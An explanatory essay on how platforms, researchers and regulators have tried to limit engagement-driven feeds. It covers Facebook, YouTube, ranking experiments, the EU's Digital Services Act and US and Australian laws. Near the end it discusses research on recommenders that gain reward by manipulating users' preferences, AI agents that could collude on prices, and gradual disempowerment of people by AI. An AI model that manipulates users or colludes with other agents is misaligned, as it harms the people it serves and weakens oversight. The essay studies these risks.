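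A conversation earned the same points whether or not it was friendly. In his 2018 complaint to Facebook, Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed cited the success of a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying. The list drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If only half counted as significant, they were worth as many points as 240,000 likes before any multipliers.

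By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but in tests in August 2018 comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. An internal note from November 2019 also credited MSI with quickly helping engagement, according to a news story carried by KEYT. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful, but in repeated surveys that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

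Publishers and politicians had meanwhile adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. Some of these critics had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that campaigns negatively may want to shift responsibility for it. But Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices, because false, toxic and violent posts were unusually common among reshares. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is a fair point about their origin, but the change could still have made them worse.

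Facebook then reversed parts of the change. One element, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if the system predicted that it would attract comments and shares further along a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this element for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending the reduction to other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition gave MSI, which Facebook had presented as a way to restrain passive viewing, priority over further restraints on the feed.

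The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had also cut the weight on angry reactions in steps, to zero in September 2020. Company data scientists then found less misinformation in people's feeds and no loss of activity. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. But in January 2025 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would phase political posts back into people's feeds and rank them more like other posts.

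### YouTube's demotion of borderline videos

YouTube took a narrower approach in January 2019, leaving its general ranking alone but recommending fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could mislead people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of videos, and that people could still find the affected videos by searching or subscribing. Up to nine outside evaluators rate each sample video using public guidelines, including doctors for some medical claims. YouTube trains a model on these ratings and uses it to assess videos on the rest of the site.

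By the end of that year YouTube had made more than 30 such changes, and the company's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos through recommendations. The figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with the start of the effort in January. It leaves out viewing through searches, links on other sites and channels people subscribed to, so total viewing of these videos may have fallen much less. Nobody outside the company could check which videos it had counted.

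Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid made the best independent check in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020). From October 2018 to February 2020, they collected over 8 million "watch next" recommendations shown beside the latest videos of more than 1,000 news and information channels. A program then estimated how likely each recommended video was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, transcript and comments.

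The share of such recommendations fell from almost 10% at its peak to a low of 3% in June 2019, which broadly agrees with YouTube's account. But if recommendations beside popular videos are given more weight, since more people see them, the share rebounded after May and ended the study only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the policy. Flat-earth and 9/11 videos had become rare, but YouTube was still recommending videos about conspiracy theories it had not named, such as QAnon. This suggests the company dealt most thoroughly with the topics it had publicised.

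Faddoul and colleagues collected recommendations without a viewing history, so they could not see what YouTube was showing to people who already watched conspiracy videos. The announcement also came just after a peak in conspiracy recommendations, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) later repeated an older study and found that recommendations had got worse on 9/11 and vaccines, partly because the supply of videos had changed. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts viewing histories from 2021 and 2022 and found that recommendations were less partisan than far-right viewers' own choices. Both results can be right, because partisan videos are not the same as conspiracy videos.

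The demotion also affected other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found that people shared the demoted conspiracy videos less on Twitter and Reddit. But on Reddit, sharing of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels rose overall, which could mean that the makers or their fans switched to milder material that the demotion did not cover.

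### Asking viewers whether it was worth it

YouTube has also changed its measure of success for all videos. Until 2012 its recommender relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. When the company added viewing time, the number of views immediately dropped by 20%. Viewing time was flawed too, because people sometimes stay up late watching things they later regret. YouTube therefore asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos that get four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have responded.

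Suppose a viewer would watch a video of an argument for ten minutes, with a 30% chance of rating it highly, and a repair guide for six minutes, with a 70% chance. Ranking by viewing time would put the argument first. Multiplying each viewing time by the chance of a high rating gives an expected valued time of 3 minutes for the argument and 4.2 for the guide, which puts the guide first. YouTube doesn't publish how much weight it gives predicted ratings relative to its other signals, so outsiders can't tell how often they change the order.

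Surveys are also poor at detecting some of the relevant harms. YouTube notes that some people are very satisfied with flat-earth videos, and it lets the borderline rule override their ratings. A student might give every clip on TikTok five stars and still be willing to pay for her whole college to leave the app, because her ratings of individual clips don't capture her objection to everyone using it.

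### Trials that needed no permission

Researchers outside the companies can test limits that no platform has adopted. In 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-sort the X feeds of 1,256 Americans as the pages loaded. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility, including support for political violence and rejection of any cooperation between the parties, and flagged those that showed at least four. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another group's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were not re-sorted.

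In a survey the day after the trial, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the improvement to three years of change in the American population. Yet it took a cut of about 91% in the flagged posts the first group saw to produce that improvement. The margin of error for the improvement runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the trial did not test how long the effect lasts.

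Platforms would also want to know how calmer feeds affect engagement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 draft by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, reported no significant change. In the published version, people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

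In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on desktop computers. About 2,700 of them kept the platforms' own rankings. For the others, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings for up to six months around the same election. Several of these alternatives drew on bridging-based ranking.

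Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on both sides of a divide like. Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans see two posts. The first gets 60 likes from Democrats and 2 from Republicans, and the second gets 25 from each. A ranking by total likes puts the first post on top, with 62 against 50. A bridging rule could instead rank each post by its likes from the less enthusiastic side, which would put the second post on top, with 25 against 2. In the trial, one ranking replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable. Two more promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Of the last two, one added news from 95 credible sources and the other added posts that contradicted stereotypes of the parties.

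The five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 1.5 degrees on average. On a broader index of polarisation, the average effect was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people to about 51st place. Only the ranking that added news and the one that demoted outrage had significant effects individually, each about 0.04 standard deviations; the two purest forms of bridging did not. Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the rankings from one another, so the results do not show that bridging fails, but they support it only weakly. They also found no effect on support for political violence or on what people knew about the news.

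Smaller tests of how readers perceive feeds have been more encouraging. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that readers considered the re-ranked comments more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. In a test on the social network Bluesky, described in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), ranking posts by engagement made people think politics was more polarised. The researchers' alternative limits the reach of the most extreme users.

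The new rankings cut time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but raised it on X by 19. People also reported a slightly worse experience, mainly with the added news and the posts about stereotypes. The ranking that demoted outrage is the most attractive of the five because it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experience.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because the ranking would also cover phones and give creators a reason to change what they post. The experiment can't test this because of the interference problem. They may be right, but Facebook also expected its 2018 change to bring out friendlier behaviour, and creators instead found that attacks earned more points. Some of the team are now building feeds for Bluesky that would let people use such rankings on a live network, according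 to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

### A penalty for changing the user

These limits all act on kinds of content. A closer counterpart to the side-effect penalty would charge a recommender for changing the person who uses it, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, designed one. An ordinary recommender tries to show items that the user values at the time. If it has changed her preferences, it still gets full credit for satisfying the new ones. The penalised version maximises the total over time of

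value under her current preferences + ν₁ × value under her starting preferences + ν₂ × value under the preferences she would have had with a random feed

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Carroll and colleagues call the last two sets of preferences "safe". They measure a shift by how much more she values her feed with her current preferences than she would with the safe ones. Subtracting that difference from the objective comes to the same thing as adding the last two terms, with suitable weights.

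Suppose a woman would have valued a repair guide at 5 and an argument about helmets at 2 when she joined a video app. After months of watching arguments, she values the guide at 4 and the argument at 8, so an ordinary recommender shows her the argument. The penalised recommender adds two terms to each video's current value: its value under the tastes she had when she joined, and its value under the tastes she would have now if her feed had been random. If both terms have a weight of 1 and a random feed would have left her tastes unchanged, the argument scores 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 and the guide scores 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, so the penalised recommender shows her the guide.

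Nobody can observe what a real person would have wanted under a different feed, so the method trains a model on past records of what users saw and chose, and uses it to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Some preferences made these users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could gain by steering them towards those preferences. In the table, "far-sighted" recommenders maximise the total over the whole simulation, and "short-sighted" ones optimise only for the next choice.

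| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under starting preferences | Under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty did best on the usual measure, but its users got nothing of value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed that but reduced engagement by 30%. The reduction was 14% when the recommenders trained on the learned model of users instead of the simulated users. Neither figure estimates what a real platform would lose, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewards manipulation.

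Both baselines have problems that Krakovna and colleagues found in their vase and sushi examples. A recommender penalized for moving someone away from her starting preferences has an incentive to keep her interested in bicycle repair for life, even if she would happily have moved on to gardening. The random-feed baseline allows for natural change, but in Jiang and colleagues' model even random recommendations slowly push interests to extremes. The penalty also applies to every unlisted change, so it would penalize a feed that taught someone to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat a large shift as a reason to investigate.

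A random feed also draws on videos that people made for engagement-ranked apps, so the baseline already includes much of those apps' combined effect. A recommender could therefore pass the test while leaving in place whatever changes the other feeds had caused in its users, much as a pricing program could keep its price at €1.72 without penalty.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and other co-authors compared eight definitions of what an AI system should do for people whose preferences can change. They found that each definition either allowed unwanted influence or was too cautious. Members of the 2022 team have since worked on studies of real users: Carroll on Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Those studies measured or changed what people see, but they did not penalise shifts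 in preferences, and neither does the scoring formula that X published in 2026.

### What it costs to hold back

The limits that lasted longest seem to have hurt business the least. YouTube argues that borderline videos lose it money because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them, and that most viewers dislike them. When it demoted sensational tabloid videos, viewing time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Faddoul and colleagues doubt that extreme videos are bad for business, and they cite Zuckerberg's view that such content draws more engagement on social media. Perhaps YouTube and Facebook are both right about their own sites, since an angry comment earned a post points on Facebook, while advertisers may leave YouTube if their ads appear beside borderline videos.

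Facebook had more to lose from a broad limit. Facebook and Instagram brought in most of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. If revenue moved in step with use, a 1% fall in use would cost about $860 million a year, while calmer political debate would not appear in the accounts. But the expected loss may not happen. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero apparently did not reduce activity, yet Facebook took more than two years to do it.

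Platforms may be cautious about limiting their own feeds because viewers could leave for an app with no such limit, but the evidence on how many would leave is poor. Stray and colleagues changed three platforms at once, so some of the extra time users spent on X may have come from Facebook. Their trial therefore can't show what would happen to a company that acted alone.

A platform's leaders can drop even an inexpensive limit on its feed. Elon Musk could change Twitter's ranking after buying the company, and Meta restored political posts without a change of owner. CBS News reports that YouTube dropped its separate COVID-19 rules in 2024. At the time, Republicans in Congress were pressing technology companies to undo policies from the Biden years. In September 2025, YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a congressional committee that the Biden administration had pressed it over COVID-19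 videos, and it promised banned creators a way to return. The committee's senior Democrat responded in a letter (Raskin, 2025), citing testimony in which a YouTube vice-president recalled no such pressure. The COVID-19 rules covered which videos YouTube removed, not which it recommended, but YouTube could also stop demoting borderline videos whenever it wanted.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company weakened such a limit. The public learned how MSI worked from leaked documents, more than three years after the change. Faddoul and colleagues could track YouTube's recommendations from outside only for viewers without a history, and browser extensions don't capture activity on phones, where most people use social media. A company can also announce a limit, report its own figure for the result and later stop reporting it. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to solve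 part of this problem by requiring the largest platforms to assess their risks and submit to outside audits.

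## Laws and court rulings on feeds

A legal limit on feeds can stay in force after a company's chief executive stops supporting it. It can also bind competitors at the same time, so that no company loses viewers by being the only one to limit its feed. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has gone furthest in regulating how feeds rank content. American states, Australia and China have partly regulated other things, such as the feeds children get or the accounts they may open.

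### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The latest annual report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, draws on assessments from 23 such platforms and two such search engines.

All but the smallest platforms must state the main criteria their recommenders use and explain why some count for more than others. They don't have to give numbers, so a company with X's weights could say that replies matter more than likes without revealing that a reply counts ten times as much. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that works without profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as what someone has watched. Some comply by offering a chronological feed.

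The broadest duty requires each of the largest platforms to assess once a year the "systemic risks" that come from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it, including risks to elections, children and mental health. The platform must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, submit to an outside audit and publish the reports.

Each company assesses the "systemic" risks of only its own service. If creators make hostile clips because five apps reward them, each app's owner can correctly report that changing its own ranking would do little. In its report, the Board brings the assessments together and warns that business models built on engagement may lead to designs that make the risks worse. But it deliberately avoids calling any company's measures good practice and sets no target for the platforms as a whole.

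The assessments also leave out much of what a regulator would need to judge whether a measure worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) compared Snap's and YouTube's assessments with internal documents that came out in American lawsuits. Both companies had detailed data on users' behaviour and the means to evaluate their safety measures, but the institute found that their assessments mostly described policies, features and processes. A regulator may therefore learn that an app has a screen-time reminder but not whether users close the app when it appears.

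### Who chooses a feed without profiling

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025 over the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The feeds were hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), Meta had told the court that such changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it made them in three.

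About 4% of users still had the old design until at least mid-March 2026, which Meta attributed to bugs. An appeal court upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty for breaking it to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order is binding, but it covers only users in the Netherlands and does not restrict how Meta ranks posts for those who keep the profiled feed.

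EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, submitted its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* to the Belgian regulator in March 2026. EDRi says that YouTube users can get recommendations without profiling only by turning off their watch history and losing the record of what they have seen. People may not want to give up that record, and the screens for setting up an account don't mention the option to avoid profiling. A list that helps someone find an old video need not feed into the ranking, though YouTube could reply that a recommender without profiling should not keep a viewing history.

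There appears to be no published figure for how many Europeans choose a feed without profiling. The European Commission enforces the act against the largest platforms. In August 2025, about two years after platforms began offering the option, it was looking for outside experts to help it find out how often people switch.

The nearest figures are older and come from elsewhere. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites 2022 research on Twitter in which between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. In a later experiment on X by Gauthier and co-authors, 24% of participants had already been using the chronological feed, but they were people willing to join a paid study. An internal Meta document from 2021 better shows how much the default matters: 0.72% of users turned on a setting that hid like counts when it was off by default, while 35% left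 it on when it was on by default.

Suppose 5% of users switch away from the ranked feed, and each then sees 20 hostile posts in every 100 instead of 30. The average over all users falls from 30 to 29.5, and creators still reach 95% of the audience through the ranked feed, so they have little reason to change what they make. The option may be worth having for the people who use it, but it does very little to reduce the joint effect unless it becomes the default.

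### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission began to challenge the ranked feed itself. Under the DSA, the Commission issues "preliminary findings" to set out what it thinks a company has done wrong. The company can then examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*.

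On 6 February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its time-management tools (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

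The findings against Meta on 10 July were much the same. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission demands that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented". Because the Commission doesn't say how much less, Meta could lower the weight on predicted comments by a tenth and claim to have complied, and the Commission would have to argue about whether that was enough.

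The second case against TikTok's feed, on 6 November, is more specific and concerns "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials said that one video called "what I eat in a day" may do no harm, but hundreds in a row may harm a vulnerable teenager. Such harm is a joint effect of many individually harmless videos in one feed, so a moderator who checked them one at a time would pass them all.

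The Commission found that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques for mixing up the feed didn't work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped helping after a while. It wants TikTok to recommend videos based on what users explicitly say they want rather than how long they watch. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

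Stated wishes are probably a better guide than viewing time to what a feed should show someone trying to stop watching videos about dieting. However, when Milli and co-authors re-sorted Twitter timelines by what people said they wanted, the timelines were calmer but had fewer posts from the other political side. TikTok would also have to get people to state their wishes, and most users rarely change their settings.

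None of the three cases has led to a final decision or a binding commitment. The closest the Commission has come is TikTok's commitment in August 2024 to permanently withdraw a scheme that gave TikTok Lite users points for watching videos. The scheme had run only in France and Spain, for a few weeks in April 2024 before TikTok suspended it, and withdrawing it did not change the recommender. Cecilia Isola, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, notes that appeals in earlier cases have taken a year or more.

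The Commission could also lose. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a post on Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and the decision mainly strategic and symbolic. The act's articles refer to serious harm to physical and mental well-being, but addictive behaviour appears only in the recitals, the explanatory passages at the front. However, the articles list changes to recommenders among the measures a platform may have to take. The harder part for the Commission may be showing cause and effect, because a feed full of sad videos could be making a user sad or reflecting a sadness that was already there.

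TikTok may have data that would show whether changing a feed's design protects users. According to a Bloomberg report described by Martin, the company withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. If TikTok picked the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how well the changes worked, on a scale that no outside researcher could match. Random selection would also make the withholding harder to defend, because the company suspected that the changes would protect people.

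Besides these cases, the Commission has a proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, that would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could weaken the rule considerably, because a platform that gave engagement 95% of the weight and a survey the other 5% might comply. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that the proposal would also set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Children of 13 and 14 could have only "mini accounts" run through their parents and capped at an hour a day. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to any of it.

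### American feed laws and juries

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 restricting what they call addictive feeds, which choose or order posts using information about the user. Platforms may not show such a feed to anyone under 18 unless a parent consents. Platforms may still show posts from accounts the child follows and answer searches. Because these laws change the default, they should affect far more people than the DSA's option does, though only minors.

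New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for it. She proposed those rules in September 2025, so the law could not have changed any feeds before 2026. California's law at first applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, platforms must also work out users' ages.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from children by default. The court held that whether a feed restriction is constitutional depends on how each feed works, and that NetChoice could not argue the point for all its members at once. Individual companies can still bring their own cases.

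The legal treatment of a ranked feed depends heavily on whether the feed counts as the company's speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It left open whether this is true of an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. A platform that says its feed simply gives people what they like may reassure parents, but it also weakens its claim that the feed is its own speech.

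Juries have instead acted on harm to particular people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that using them from childhood had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In the same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case mainly about the sexual exploitation of children and misleading claims about safety. The companies said they would appeal.

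The lawyers in Los Angeles challenged the apps' design because American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. The verdict concerns one plaintiff, so it doesn't establish how many others the apps have harmed, and it doesn't order any change to a feed. Six million dollars is about 16 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue, so one such verdict gives the company little financial reason to alter its ranking. But thousands of people and school districts have brought similar claims. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $12 billion, roughly the largest fine Meta could face under the DSA.

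Settlements can go further than court rulings, because a company may agree to things that no judge has ordered. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, though Commission officials told reporters that the deal "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

### Keeping children off, and China's off switch

Australia has restricted who may have an account, not how platforms rank content. Since 10 December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. By mid-January 2026, the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian regulator. That figure doesn't show how many children stopped watching, since one child may have several accounts and some services can be used without one.

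Later evidence is less encouraging. Smalley reports that researchers hired by the government found 61% of children aged 12 to 15 were still accessing accounts on major platforms. That figure alone doesn't show how much use fell, but it is far from the near-complete compliance of German petrol stations with the noon rule. In September 2026 parliament doubled the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. No results on children's wellbeing seem to be available yet. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over it, but many of them are friends, so the 16-year-olds' feeds and social lives will have changed too.

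An age limit is the closest any government has come to the offer that Bursztyn and co-authors made to American students, in which nearly everyone leaves TikTok together. But a limit that most children ignore could be hardest on those who obey it. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average student was $28 worse off when everybody used it and $87 worse off as the only one to leave. If the loss from staying away is proportional to the share of others who remain, a student who obeyed the rule while 61% remained would be about $53 worse off than in a world without the app, and so worse off than before the rule. Obeying would leave the student better off than before only if fewer than about a third of the others remained. Australian 13-year-olds may be quite different from American students, and the loss may not be proportional.

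Other countries have acted before seeing results. France became the first EU country to bar under-15s from social media, with enforcement due to begin in September 2026, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms have applied since March 2022 and cover adults as well. Companies may not use algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. They must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system has attached to them. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion must register it with the government. The rules also encourage companies to break up runs of similar items, a kind of remedy that the European Commission found ineffective on TikTok. They require feeds to promote "mainstream values", so the law also serves censorship.

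The large Chinese apps complied by adding off switches and registering their algorithms. There appears to be no published study of whether people used the switches much, spent less time on the apps or felt better as a result. If Chinese users resemble Twitter's and Meta's, few will have changed the setting.

### Whether binding every rival helped

| Measure | What it acts on | Kind of rule | What anyone has measured |
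|---|---|---|---|
| DSA risk duties | Each service's own risks | Uniform design rule, but companies choose the measures | Compliance |
| DSA feed without profiling | The options on offer | Uniform design rule | Compliance |
| New York and California | Personalised feeds for minors | Uniform design rule | No effect on use or wellbeing yet |
| Los Angeles verdict | Two companies' past designs | Per-system constraint, indirectly | Harm to one person |
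| Australia | Who may have an account | Market-level rule, enforced platform by platform | Accounts removed, children still using them |
| China | Purpose and options of algorithms | Uniform design rule | Compliance |

Companies have good reason to fear changing their feeds alone. In Facebook's tests, described in Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, the longer a user's feed stayed chronological, the less time that person spent on Facebook, the less they posted and the less often they came back. A rule for all platforms should reduce each company's loss. In the earlier example of two apps that both show short clips, an app that drops them alone loses 17 of its 52 hours of viewing, but each app loses only two hours if a law makes both drop them.

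So far this advantage is mostly theoretical. The DSA binds all the large platforms, but the Commission enforces it against one company at a time. It made its first findings on addictive design against TikTok five months before it made any against Meta, and officials concede that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes. If TikTok had to change its feed first, its viewers could move to Reels or Shorts in the meantime. TikTok therefore has a reason to fight the case for as long as possible, even if it would accept the same rule for everyone. Smaller apps are exempt from the strictest duties, so a new app could grow by using the kind of feed its larger rivals had to give up.

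Rules that require platforms to offer users an option avoid this problem, but only because hardly anyone chooses it and platforms lose little. Laws that change a default or remove users would test the idea properly. Most of that testing has yet to happen in the United States, and in Australia too many children have kept their accounts for the law to be a proper test.

Hardly any of these rules sets a target for the outcome across all apps, such as the total time a child spends on feeds. Even the hour-a-day cap in the KIDS Act might not, because if each service counts its own hour, a child with four apps can watch for four hours. Chinese guidelines from 2024 come closer. They describe a "minor mode" that links the phone, the app store and the apps, with a recommended limit for the whole device of one or two hours a day depending on age, but parents have to turn the mode on.

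Under the Dutch order, Meta must now remember a user's choice of feed in the Netherlands but not in Belgium or Germany. For over two months, it also kept about 4% of Dutch users on the old design. If Meta chose those users more or less at random, its records would show how many people stay with a chronological feed once the app stops resetting it, and how much less they then use Facebook and Instagram. The Commission could ask Meta for those figures, and doing so would take far less work than building a model of users from scratch.

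## How far the two cases are a guide to AI agents

Companies and governments still need things from drivers, renters and users of feeds. Petrol stations need customers, video apps need viewers, and ministers need votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such needs have done much to keep economies, cultures and states tolerable for ordinary people, and that AI could gradually remove those needs.

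### When institutions no longer need people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions can't run without them. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than deliberate pressure, and that it is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it.

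AI that did most jobs better and more cheaply than people would weaken both kinds of influence. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also spend their growing profits on shaping laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to regain their influence. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, disobey its owner or conspire with another system.

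Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities, from relative disempowerment, in which they may live well but decide less and less. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages, roughly labour's share in the United States. If output triples and labour's share falls to 20%, wages still come to 60. Workers can buy as much as before, but four-fifths of income now goes elsewhere, so producers have less reason to cater to them. If the rest goes to human shareholders who control how it is spent, people still direct the economy, though perhaps far fewer of them.

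Pricing programs and feeds play a small part in this argument. The paper's chapter on the economy lists product recommendation, trading and logistics, but not pricing, as areas where people have already handed some choices to algorithms. Its chapter on culture says recommendation algorithms have made content more addictive. It also compares future artists who cater to AI audiences with today's creators, who adapt their work to the quirks of recommenders.

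The two cases are good evidence for only one of the paper's six main claims, that AI may more effectively pursue the rewards a market or institution already offers for outcomes that are bad for people. They are weak evidence for the claim about being needed, because a petrol station's software replaces a manager who also wanted a high margin, and drivers never depended on that manager's goodwill.

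Hammond and colleagues use pricing more directly, citing the simulation by Calvano and co-authors to support the claim that groups of agents can combine or collude to pursue goals that no single agent has. The simulation used an artificial market, though, and the German petrol study is better evidence about real ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Pricing programs | Feeds | AI agents doing most jobs |
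|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | Many sellers, sometimes with one supplier | A few large platforms | Very many agents, perhaps built on a few models |
| Harmless alone? | Often | Doubtful for the largest | Depends on the model |
| Benchmark | Competitive price, if costs are known | None agreed | Labour's share of income, at best |
| What limits the effect | Buyers leave or buy less | Viewers' time and patience | Possibly nothing |
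| Can people reverse it? | Usually | Uncertain | Doubtful |
| Whom to sue | Seller or supplier | Platform | Sometimes unclear |
| Votes and money of those harmed | Intact | Mostly intact | Shrinking |

There may be fewer independent decision-makers than agents. Software is easy to copy, so thousands of competing firms might use agents built on the same model. Q-learning programs had to relearn how to coordinate with each new partner, but two copies of a language model have the same training and might settle on the same price the first time they interact. This would be more like landlords using RealPage than rival petrol stations using separate programs.

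The lack of a benchmark is a more serious problem for AI agents than for prices. An economist who knows a station's costs can work out that €1.72 is four cents too high. Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, but they concede that culture also shapes what people want. Labour's share of income can be measured, but it would not show whether people had lost influence over culture or the state. Most other economic statistics could look excellent during relative disempowerment.

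The biggest difference is that human customers limit how far pricing algorithms and feeds can drift, while the disempowerment argument is about what happens when those limits disappear. In the petrol example, the two stations stop at €1.72 because drivers would buy too little fuel at a higher price. A video app that ruined its viewers would have nobody left to show advertisements to. No study of petrol prices or feeds can therefore show what happens without those limits.

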